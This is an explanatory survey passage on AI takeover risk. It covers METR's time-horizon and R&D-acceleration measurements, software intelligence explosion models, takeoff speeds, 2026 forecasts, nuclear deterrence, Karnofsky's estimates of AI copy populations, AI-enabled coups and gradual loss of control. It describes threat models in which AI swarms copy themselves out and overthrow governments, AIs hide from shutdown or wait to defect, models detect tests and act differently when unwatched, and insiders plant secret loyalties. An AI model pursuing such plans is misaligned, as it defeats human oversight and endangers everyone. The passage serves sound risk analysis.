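The figure of 3.6 months comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, mostly in software, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

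METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If the doubling time were off by 10%, a six-month lead would mean a time horizon between 2.9 and 3.6 times as long.

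However, a leader whose AI can do tasks three times as long is not three times as powerful, partly because the same proportional increase in task length is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

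The tasks also leave out much of what a struggle for power would involve. METR has begun to test judgement too, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly in two cases. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests of AI ability useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A strategist needs this kind of judgement, and rarely gets a clear answer about whether a plan was good.

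Even a perfect measure of ability would not be enough to predict which side would have more power, because the effect of a lead in ability depends on the contest. If one side's AI can handle a 32-hour job and the other's only a 10-hour job, the second side can often split the work into pieces and lose little. But if the task is breaking into a well-defended computer network, and only the better AI can find the flaw, a small difference in ability could decide the outcome. Power also depends on how many copies of its AI each side can run, and on its money and weapons.

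### When AI does the AI research

Nobody has yet seen AI ability double every month. Recursive self-improvement could make this happen, depending on how quickly the research gets harder. Bostrom's equation represented this as the system's resistance to being improved, which nobody could measure. Later models instead use the returns to software research, or *r*, which researchers can at least try to estimate from past data. *r* is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort so far doubles. Software has doubled in efficiency when the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers.

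Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and the first doubling takes six months. The AI workforce is then twice as large, but the next improvement is harder to find. If *r* is 1, these effects cancel out and every doubling takes six months. If *r* is 2, the second doubling takes 4.2 months, the third takes 3 and the fourth 2.1. If *r* is 0.5, the second takes a year and the third takes two. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Above the threshold of 1, growth speeds up until the software approaches some limit on its efficiency. Below 1, the AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

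This version assumes that research consists only of thinking, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes a great deal of computing power. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, so research output grows with the square root of each. Four times as much labour then yields only twice as much research. With the number of chips fixed, *r* would have to be above 2, rather than 1, for growth to speed up.

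Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tried to quantify this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They considered values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible, a range that includes both thresholds. They guessed that fully automating AI research would probably compress more than three years of progress into less than one, but probably not more than ten years.

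A lead in software need not bring an equal lead in weapons. For example, an AI company could be years ahead in hacking but only months ahead in missiles. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science the most, because much of the progress in those fields can come from reasoning and simulation. They expect smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

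In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad mostly questions whether growth could keep speeding up, because good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold back a whole process, and computers run into physical limits. Thorstad thinks predictions of sustained acceleration therefore need strong evidence. The futurist Naam (2026) comes to a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself. Naam adds that better AI may be necessary just to keep progress at its present pace.

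These are good reasons to doubt a runaway explosion, but a decisive lead doesn't require one. Suppose a project doubles its ability six times in six months and then stops improving. A rival six months behind would then be 64 times less capable, and would catch up six months later. Whether the leader could dominate depends mainly on what it could do in those months.

### Fast and slow takeoff

Paul Christiano made a well-known case for slow takeoff in the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth. World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double, while doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year. Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an AI that can do everything,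 people will have built a slightly worse one and will already be using it. On this view, the first superintelligence would face companies and armies already using AI almost as good.

Kokotajlo's reply, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), accepted the slower pace but argued that it didn't rule out a decisive lead. Countries and companies have often been months or years ahead of their rivals. When technology changes slowly, such a lead means slightly better equipment, but once progress speeds up, the same number of months covers far more new technology. In the table above, a six-month lead grows from 1.4 times to 64 times as the doubling time falls from a year to a month.

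The argument depends on leads staying about as long in calendar time as they were before. They might get shorter, because a follower can copy what the leader has shown to be possible, and Pimpale notes that secrets leak. A leader could lengthen its lead by keeping its best models to itself, but it would lose the income from selling them. Protecting an AI company from spies keeps dangerous models away from thieves, but also protects the company's lead over everyone else. People who worry mainly about a rogue AI will want very strong security, while those who worry that one company could dominate the world will also want some outside check on what that company does with its lead.

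### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The feedback model was largely guesswork until companies began to let outsiders measure the effect. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, examining how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

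The main public evidence is an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

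The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may be more useful than either number for judging whether one company could pull ahead. If the gap is real, Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals. But METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In either case, the gap would be weak evidence of a growing lead.

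The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. Readers therefore have to rely largely on the judgement of METR, which took no payment for the work.

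If training compute keeps growing at its early 2025 rate, doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require software progress to run about 2.7 times as fast. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures for early 2025, training compute was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better training methods and improvements made after training each contributed a further threefold. Multiplied together, these come to about 40-fold a year. Twice that pace is 40-fold every six months, or roughly 1,600-fold a year. With compute still contributing only 4.5-fold, software would have to contribute about 360-fold instead of 9-fold, which means 8.5 doublings a year instead of 3.2.

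This agrees with Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 times, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain. Since experiments limit how much extra labour can help, researchers' work has to speed up by roughly the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. It may now have to speed up by about 10 times, because a year of faster progress has already used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that their work has sped up by about 12 times. These self-reports could be too high, but they are in the range the model predicts.

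Even so, we can't tell from one year at double speed whether the feedback is above the threshold. Progress could settle at the new pace, or slow again as ideas get harder to find. If METR repeats the measurement in a year and finds Anthropic progressing at three or four times the old rate without a matching rise in computing power, that will be much stronger evidence of self-sustaining growth.

### The forecasts of November 2026

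The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described superintelligence arriving in 2027. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that real progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), was only slightly earlier.

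METR's report then had a much larger effect. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using it. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

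Lifland and colleagues' central estimates for the arrival of the superhuman researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. That is a narrow range for such a large event, but the methods share many assumptions and mostly rely on the same year of data. The group says the biggest reason for the change was METR's report, so the report's uncertainties also apply to the forecast.

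Christiano's warning was more alarming, partly because he had recently joined OpenAI's board and had earlier led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, though he was speaking for himself. According to Patel's introduction to an interview with him, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. He puts the chance of an actual takeover in that time at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The second figure is lower because an AI that could overthrow the government might not do so. Over three years, he puts the chance of a takeover at close to 50% if the companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

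Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, outlines the path Christiano has in mind, which could take as little as 6 to 12 months, though Christiano stresses that the timing is very uncertain. A swarm of AI agents inside a company gains control of it and copies itself to the outside world. Billions of copies take over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the US government. Christiano thinks AI companies should pause work on better algorithms “right now” until they can protect their models and research from theft, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development, and slowing down would then be too risky for any company.

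If superintelligence arrived in 2027, there would also be no time for the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano, in 2018, expected to come first, so it would be a fast takeoff by his definition.

Other forecasters changed their estimates less. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and argues that people who needed METR's report to change their minds should have done so months earlier. The researcher Ege Erdil debated Kokotajlo later in November. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both thought that even a 20% chance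 called for a serious plan.

### The sceptics' case

Narayanan, writing on Substack as aisnakeoil, answered such forecasts in September, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research it hands over to AI. He argued that giving AI a task is several steps away from an intelligence explosion, and that each step could fail. The AI has to do the task without help, the whole research process has to run without people, progress has to get faster as a result, and that faster progress has to speed up further progress. There is a precedent in software, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. These companies release new versions somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether their users are much better off.

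Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, such as deciding what to do next, which is essential but hard to specify. That would limit the speed of research, and he values this limit because it gives people regular chances to notice problems. He would rather regulate the fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement, than limit computing power. He also argues that even a closed loop might not produce superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI.

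METR's report, which came out about six weeks later, weakens one part of this argument. It is evidence that handing work to AI has sped up progress, at least on well-specified tasks at one company. It does not show that people have become unnecessary. METR found that models are poor at designing useful tests, which suggests that they still can't do some of the work between tasks.

Naam's second essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), was published after METR's report and challenges the measurements. It compares extrapolations from METR's time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google on real research work. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's estimate and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.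 If real work is the better guide, the doubling time is longer than 3.6 months, and a six-month lead means a time horizon less than 3.2 times as long.

The data from inside the companies is better evidence about everyday research than any benchmark, but critics have told Naam that some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are. They also say that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Anthropic has not published comparable figures, which Naam calls irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Publishing them would help settle whether METR's benchmarks and Naam's workplace data conflict.

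The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that it would take many more inventions, and that making language models bigger won't be enough. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s. Nobody has a design for superintelligence, but the idea behind recursive self-improvement is that AI could make the missing inventions, and the age of that idea is no evidence against it. Newport's essay predates METR's report and doesn't estimate how much AI speeds up research, which is what the disagreement now depends on. He does expect reckless experiments by AI companies to cause real damage, mostly through cyberattacks.

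### Nuclear deterrence

Even a long lead might not be decisive against a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Pimpale lists three conditions for deterrence: the victim's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, enough of their weapons must survive, and the retaliation must hurt the attacker. Advanced AI might undermine any of these by helping to kill or isolate the leaders, find the submarines and mobile launchers that are supposed to survive, or design defences that shoot down the remaining missiles.

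In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted that AI would enable a country to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The attacker would need to be nearly certain of destroying everything at once, because a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. It could never rehearse the operation, and the enemy would be taking countermeasures. Even with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, the attacker would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all, if the chances are independent.

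The chances might not be independent, though. All the launchers receive orders from the same few people over connected communication systems. An attack that corrupted those systems could disable the whole arsenal at once, so a lead in software would probably help most with this kind of attack. It would help less with missile defence, because someone would still have to build and test thousands of interceptors, and six months is a short time for that.

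An attack on communications would also have to stay secret beforehand, since the victim could repair the weakness once it knew. Pimpale points out that a secret capability can't serve as a threat and doesn't benefit its holder until the holder uses it. A country that could disable its rival's arsenal might therefore feel pressure to act before the rival found out.

According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Pimpale discusses, countries that expect a rival to gain a decisive advantage have a strong reason to sabotage its AI projects first, through cyberattacks or by bombing data centres. Today's data centres are easy targets for both. Such attacks could keep any one country from getting far ahead, but they could also start a war over an advantage that never existed, because a country might attack in the mistaken belief that its rival was about to gain one.

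These points about deterrence apply to states, which have cities to lose. Pimpale notes that a dictator who did not care about citizens' lives would be hard to deter, and the same might be true of an AI. The AI would still need chips and electricity, so a threat to destroy its data centres could restrain it if their locations were known. That threat would not work against an AI running on computers in dozens of countries, including the defender's own.

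## Takeover by AI that is not superintelligent

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs no more capable than skilled people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. By defeat he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He accepted that a superintelligence might do this with the cognitive superpowers Bostrom described, but thought the danger would remain without them. He left the question of why AIs would want to do this for later essays.

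### Karnofsky's calculation

Training an AI system takes an enormous amount of computing power, and when training ends, the same computers can run copies of the system. Karnofsky imagined that the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely would arrive around 2036. Using a report by Cotra that compares AI with the human brain, he assumed that training this system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years, so the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year each.

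That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. It is also 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at about 5 billion. He regards this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their number might soon reach billions.

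Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a population this large of highly skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most people would find that alarming. But AIs, unlike people on another planet, would depend at least at first on electricity and machinery that people on Earth control.

The argument works only if training costs far more than running a copy of the AI, each copy matches a capable remote worker, and the copies act together. Karnofsky defends the first two conditions with estimates but assumes the third.

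### How many copies there could be

Training a model does take far more computing power than running one instance of it. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, companies commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of specialised chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. A cluster of 30,000 chips could run about 1,000 instances of 30 chips each. An instance can work on many jobs at once, but each would have to handle 300,000 to reach Karnofsky's total.

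A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* suggested another check. Processing a word takes a broadly similar amount of computing in training and in use, so if a company spends its training budget again on running the model, the model produces about as many words as it was trained on. With today's quantities of text, this gives a much smaller population than Karnofsky's, although the commenter thought it supported him. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* equates 500 words per second with 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that a person thinks at about 10 words per second. At that rate, a person who never slept would think 315 million words in a year. If a company trained a model on 30 trillion words, the same budget would produce about 95,000 years of thinking, roughly 3,000 times less than Karnofsky's figure. The commenter warned that the method could be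 off by a factor of ten in either direction, which would still leave a large gap.

However, AI companies own many more chips than they use to train any one model. A reader of *Counting AGIs*, a later estimate of the first population of human-level AIs, argued that the important figure is how much of the world's computing power runs such systems. Several estimates use this broader approach. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) compares the amount of text that OpenAI's models process each day with the amount a person reads, thinks and writes. In Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Jason Li estimates how many AI agents could run on the memory chips that manufacturers ship through 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a figure for a single developer in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026).

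| Estimate | Number of copies | Computers | Ability of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | About 300 million for a year | Those that trained the system | Any remote job, at human level |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 7 million | OpenAI's | Only tasks that AI could already do |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Millions, at 10 to 100 times human speed | Those that trained the system, around 2027 | Above a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields |
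| AI 2027, for late 2027 | About 1 million, at 50 times human speed | 6% of one leading company's | Superintelligent |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 33 to 171 million at once | All those using AI memory shipped through 2027 | That of leading models |

A million copies at 50 times human speed could do as much thinking as 50 million people, though Amodei notes that fast copies may still have to wait for physical processes or slower software. Karnofsky's total therefore looks far too high for one of today's training clusters but plausible for the whole industry's chips within a few years. All these figures are very uncertain. When Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on the brain's computing power instead of text, it got about 100,000 workers rather than 7 million.

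The number of copies would grow quickly as costs fell. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, a budget that pays for a million copies this year would pay for 13 million next year and 169 million the year after. The first human-level systems might be expensive to run, though, because recent models often do better when they use more computing power on each problem. There might then be few copies at first and many a year or two later, which would give people some time to test the system before it was widely copied.

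### Whether ordinary ability is enough

Discussions of large AI populations often start from Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking ten times as fast as we do. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. His estimate doesn't show that human-level ability would be enough, because his geniuses are well above that level. Karnofsky makes a bolder claim, since the AI copies he describes have only the abilities of well-paid professionals.

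No public model yet meets even Karnofsky's standard across all remote work. David Owen and Lynette Bye, writing for Epoch AI in October 2026, concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research. Progress has been fast enough that this may soon change.

Large numbers also help much more with some kinds of work than with others. A hundred million extra programmers could search a great deal of software for flaws, because they can divide the work. They could not finish a clinical trial in a week, and they would still need a factory to build any weapons they designed. A manager with a million new employees would also first have to work out what they should do and who should check the results. A large population of ordinary ability would therefore be most dangerous in hacking, research that needs no laboratory, and mass persuasion. It would have more trouble turning these skills into physical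 force.

### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. *Some thoughts on “AI could defeat all of us combined”* objects that this assumes very smooth coordination, and probably something like a central planning body with a detailed, constantly updated picture of the world. It asks what abilities an AI would need to match the US military's picture, and what warning signs would appear along the way. Both questions are harder to answer than how many copies of an AI could run.

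Copies of one model would have the same training, but if that training made each copy loyal to its own employer, the copies would be as divided as their employers. They would be more likely to unite if training had given them all the same goal for the world, or a wish to be free of human control.

AIs with different aims might still form an alliance, as rival human groups sometimes do against a common enemy. Karnofsky agreed with a reader who made this point, and added that he would feel extremely nervous if humanity's main protection were that AIs wanting to defeat it couldn't agree with each other.

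Another reader asked how the AIs would come to trust one another. Karnofsky had suggested that they could open email accounts and write to each other, and the reader wondered what would stop a person from pretending to be an AI and asking about the plan. A more sophisticated method would have a similar problem, because a tool that lets one AI verify another's intentions would probably help people verify them too. So if AIs can easily trust one another, people may find it easier to oversee them. Karnofsky replied that nobody should take powerful alignment techniques for granted. The reader answered that the objection didn't depend on having them. This seems right, because the objection is that trust among AIs and human oversight of them are linked, however hard each is to achieve.

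Copies of the same model may be an exception. Each could predict what the others would do from its own inclinations, without needing proof. But people could also use this similarity by inviting one copy to join a staged plot to see how it responds. However, a model may detect such tests. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified some of Anthropic's tests as tests, and that a model behaved worse after researchers altered its internal workings so that it treated a test as real.

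One reader compared the copies to a large population of slaves and pointed out that slave revolts have usually failed, partly because owners take precautions. Haiti is the great exception. Enslaved people there outnumbered everyone else by about eight to one and won independence in 1804, which somewhat supports Karnofsky's emphasis on numbers. But the Haitian rebels could also physically seize land and weapons, and they had years of fighting in which to become an army.

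### Whether rival AIs would restrain them

If some AIs rebelled, others might help to stop them. One LessWrong reader expected companies to supervise their AI workers quite effectively with other AI, since a company wants its systems to serve the company's interests. Karnofsky thinks a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI, but not to one in which the AIs side with one another. In that case, the outcome depends on the combined strength of all AIs compared with that of people.

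A revolt by a single company's model is somewhat less worrying because any one company uses only a minority of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (May 2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. If every copy of OpenAI's model had rebelled on the company's own chips, they would have had at most about 15% of the total. But many of the other chips run weaker models or do unrelated work, and the leading companies' share may grow.

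A balance of power also depends on the AIs failing independently. Suppose five companies each have a model with a 10% chance of turning against people. If the chances are independent, all five turn in only one case in 100,000. If every failure comes from one flaw in a shared training method, all five turn in one case in ten. Amodei fears something closer to the second case. People vary enormously, whereas AI companies use broadly similar methods, and many systems may derive from a few underlying models. This is a good reason for developers to use different methods to train the AIs that do the work and the AIs that supervise them.

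A majority of loyal AIs might not prevent a disaster if attacking is much easier than defending. For example, a few misaligned copies could cause enormous harm with a pathogen before the others could respond. Causing that harm would not give them control of society, so this possibility is more a reason not to rely on a balance of power than a reason to think a takeover would succeed.

### Whether people could switch them off

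Karnofsky accepts that AIs' dependence on computers would make a takeover harder, but doesn't find this very comforting. AIs might evade a shutdown by hiding their activities or by finding people willing to keep computers running for them. People would probably use other AIs to look for the hidden ones, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether those AIs were trustworthy.

Some readers thought Karnofsky underestimated the physical obstacles. One argued that AIs that destroyed humanity would not survive unless they already had enough robots to run power stations, drive trucks and build more robots. This reader estimated that they would need at least many thousands of human-like robots, and that a million would probably be enough. Another replied that AIs could survive for decades on existing chips and scrap metal. The first answered that robots wear out too, so the AIs would still need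 a working robot factory.

This dispute matters less if the AIs want to rule, because they could keep human workers alive. Amodei points out that AIs could also control existing machines such as self-driving cars, and that people already do a lot on behalf of others they have never met. But workers can refuse, so AIs that depended on them would need a way to make them obey. A lack of superintelligence would matter most here, because a superintelligence might invent a quick way to do without people, while AIs of ordinary ability would have to build up robots and weapons through much the same industrial steps as human engineers. That would give people more time to notice and respond, provided that switching the AIs off wouldn't already do too much damage.

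However, people might not get a clear warning. Karnofsky compares a takeover to a revolution, in which most rebels avoid hopeless attacks on the government and wait until they see a chance to win together. If AIs waited in the same way, years of good behaviour would be weak evidence about what they would do once they had a real chance. Limiting the number of AIs would help only until someone bought or rented enough computing power to create many more.

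### Takeover by people using AI

A small group of people could also use AI to take power, without any AI turning against its users. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove a long-standing check on rulers, their need for other people's help. A coup leader needs soldiers to use force and officials to carry out orders, and will fail if they refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but the attempt collapsed within three days after soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament building. A leader who could use machines in place of soldiers and officials might not face such refusals.

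The report describes three ways this could happen. In one, a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader rather than to the law. A head of state would be best placed to do this because they have the authority to order it. The AI would need to do each job well enough to replace the person, which could require only human ability or less. Replacing soldiers would also require large numbers of robots or autonomous weapons. The leader might not have to replace a whole army, since some coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the other units stayed in their barracks.

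Someone inside an AI company could instead train a model to serve them secretly while it appeared to serve everyone else. If AI did most of the work of building later models, it might pass the hidden loyalty on to them, and a government that trusted the company might then install those models throughout its armed forces. Secret loyalty requires more of the AI than open loyalty does, because the AI must behave normally in testing and everyday use, understand whom it really serves, and judge when to act. The plotter must also get past colleagues and security staff, which becomes easier as AI replaces them.

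A few company executives or officials might also seize power through exclusive access to the best AI. If their systems were far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking or planning, they might use them to overpower the state. This is the hardest of the three routes, because the group starts without control of an army and its success would depend on how large its lead was and how long it lasted. But having many AI workers could partly make up for their not being superintelligent. An executive who could secretly direct a million expert-level AI workers would need far fewer human conspirators, which would reduce the risk of one of them telling the police.

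Alignment alone would not prevent these coups, because an AI that reliably does what its user intends would also do so for a coup leader. Amodei treats the seizure of power by a dictator or a company as a separate danger from rogue AI. Preventing such a seizure would require AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, outside experts who check for hidden loyalties, and rules that stop any one person from controlling the most powerful systems.

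A coup could also turn into a takeover by AI. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* said that if AIs seized a country on someone's orders and then handed over the power, alignment would seem to be working. But the reader also thought that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AIs to keep the power. The leader would have to trust the AIs with armed force, and could not easily use people to control them because the AIs would have replaced those people. The leader might therefore give an army to an AI that could never have acquired one by itself.

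Doubting that superintelligence is possible is not enough reason to dismiss takeover. An AI of ordinary ability would need some other way to gain enough power to rule, which could be a huge number of copies acting together or human backers who already hold some power. Human backing seems more plausible, because there have always been leaders willing to seize power, whereas nobody has yet seen millions of AIs agree on a plan against their owners.

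## Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control of society without anyone choosing to hand it over, through millions of ordinary decisions, as when a company replaces its accountants with AI or a minister asks an AI to draft a law. This would not require anyone to seize power or any AI to aim for it. Three well-known accounts describe how this could happen, and they assume very different levels of AI ability.

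### Getting what people can measure

Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the point that trial and error needs results that can be measured quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. This method can't teach them how to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. Machine learning can test far more strategies than people can, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between progress on goals that are easy to measure and progress on other goals.

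Suppose a city rewards its police for receiving fewer complaints and making residents feel safer. At first, preventing crime is the best way to improve both figures. Once AI has exhausted the honest methods, hiding failures and discouraging complaints may work better. Officials notice this and choose a better measure. Christiano thinks such fixes would work for a while, but as the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to make the fixes too, and would have to judge that AI by yet another measure. The same could happen in companies and legislatures. Since people really would be getting richer for some time, there might never be a moment when most of them agreed that things had gone wrong. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's similar worry that in 5 to 20 years “all humans will just have no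 idea what is happening anymore”.

No single system in Christiano's story has to be superintelligent, but AI in general has to be very capable. It must run much of the economy and government, and be so good at manipulation that human reasoning can't compete. One contributor to a LessWrong discussion of the essay made this point under the heading *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT “narrow”*. The story also assumes a fairly slow takeoff, because AI would need time to spread through society.

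The other half of Christiano's essay does describe a takeover. Training rewards good behavior, and behaving well is a good way to gain influence, so training might produce AI systems that seek influence. They would be useful and obedient until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack left society unable to recover from all of them failing at once. Then they would stop obeying. Christiano said machines might take control by force perhaps a year after people lost the ability to steer society. He therefore saw the slow loss of control mainly as the last period when people could prevent a takeover. Anyone who thinks a takeover is impossible has to imagine the slow loss continuing indefinitely, which is not quite what he predicted.

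### Smaller harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an existential risk that requires much less of AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence would abruptly wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, AI would cause many smaller disruptions that weaken society over the years, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

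| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each doing limited damage |
| How the harm spreads | Rapidly, through almost every part of society | Within particular areas, such as finance or the media, which then affect one another |
| How the catastrophe develops | It accelerates, with nothing to hold it back | Society grows more fragile until a shock sets off the collapse |

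Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario for 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use hijacked refrigerators and other connected devices to attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise can make deadly pathogens. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

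Society survives all of this until an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. Riots break out, and years of disinformation have left people so divided and distrustful that governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more and more errors as conditions change. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

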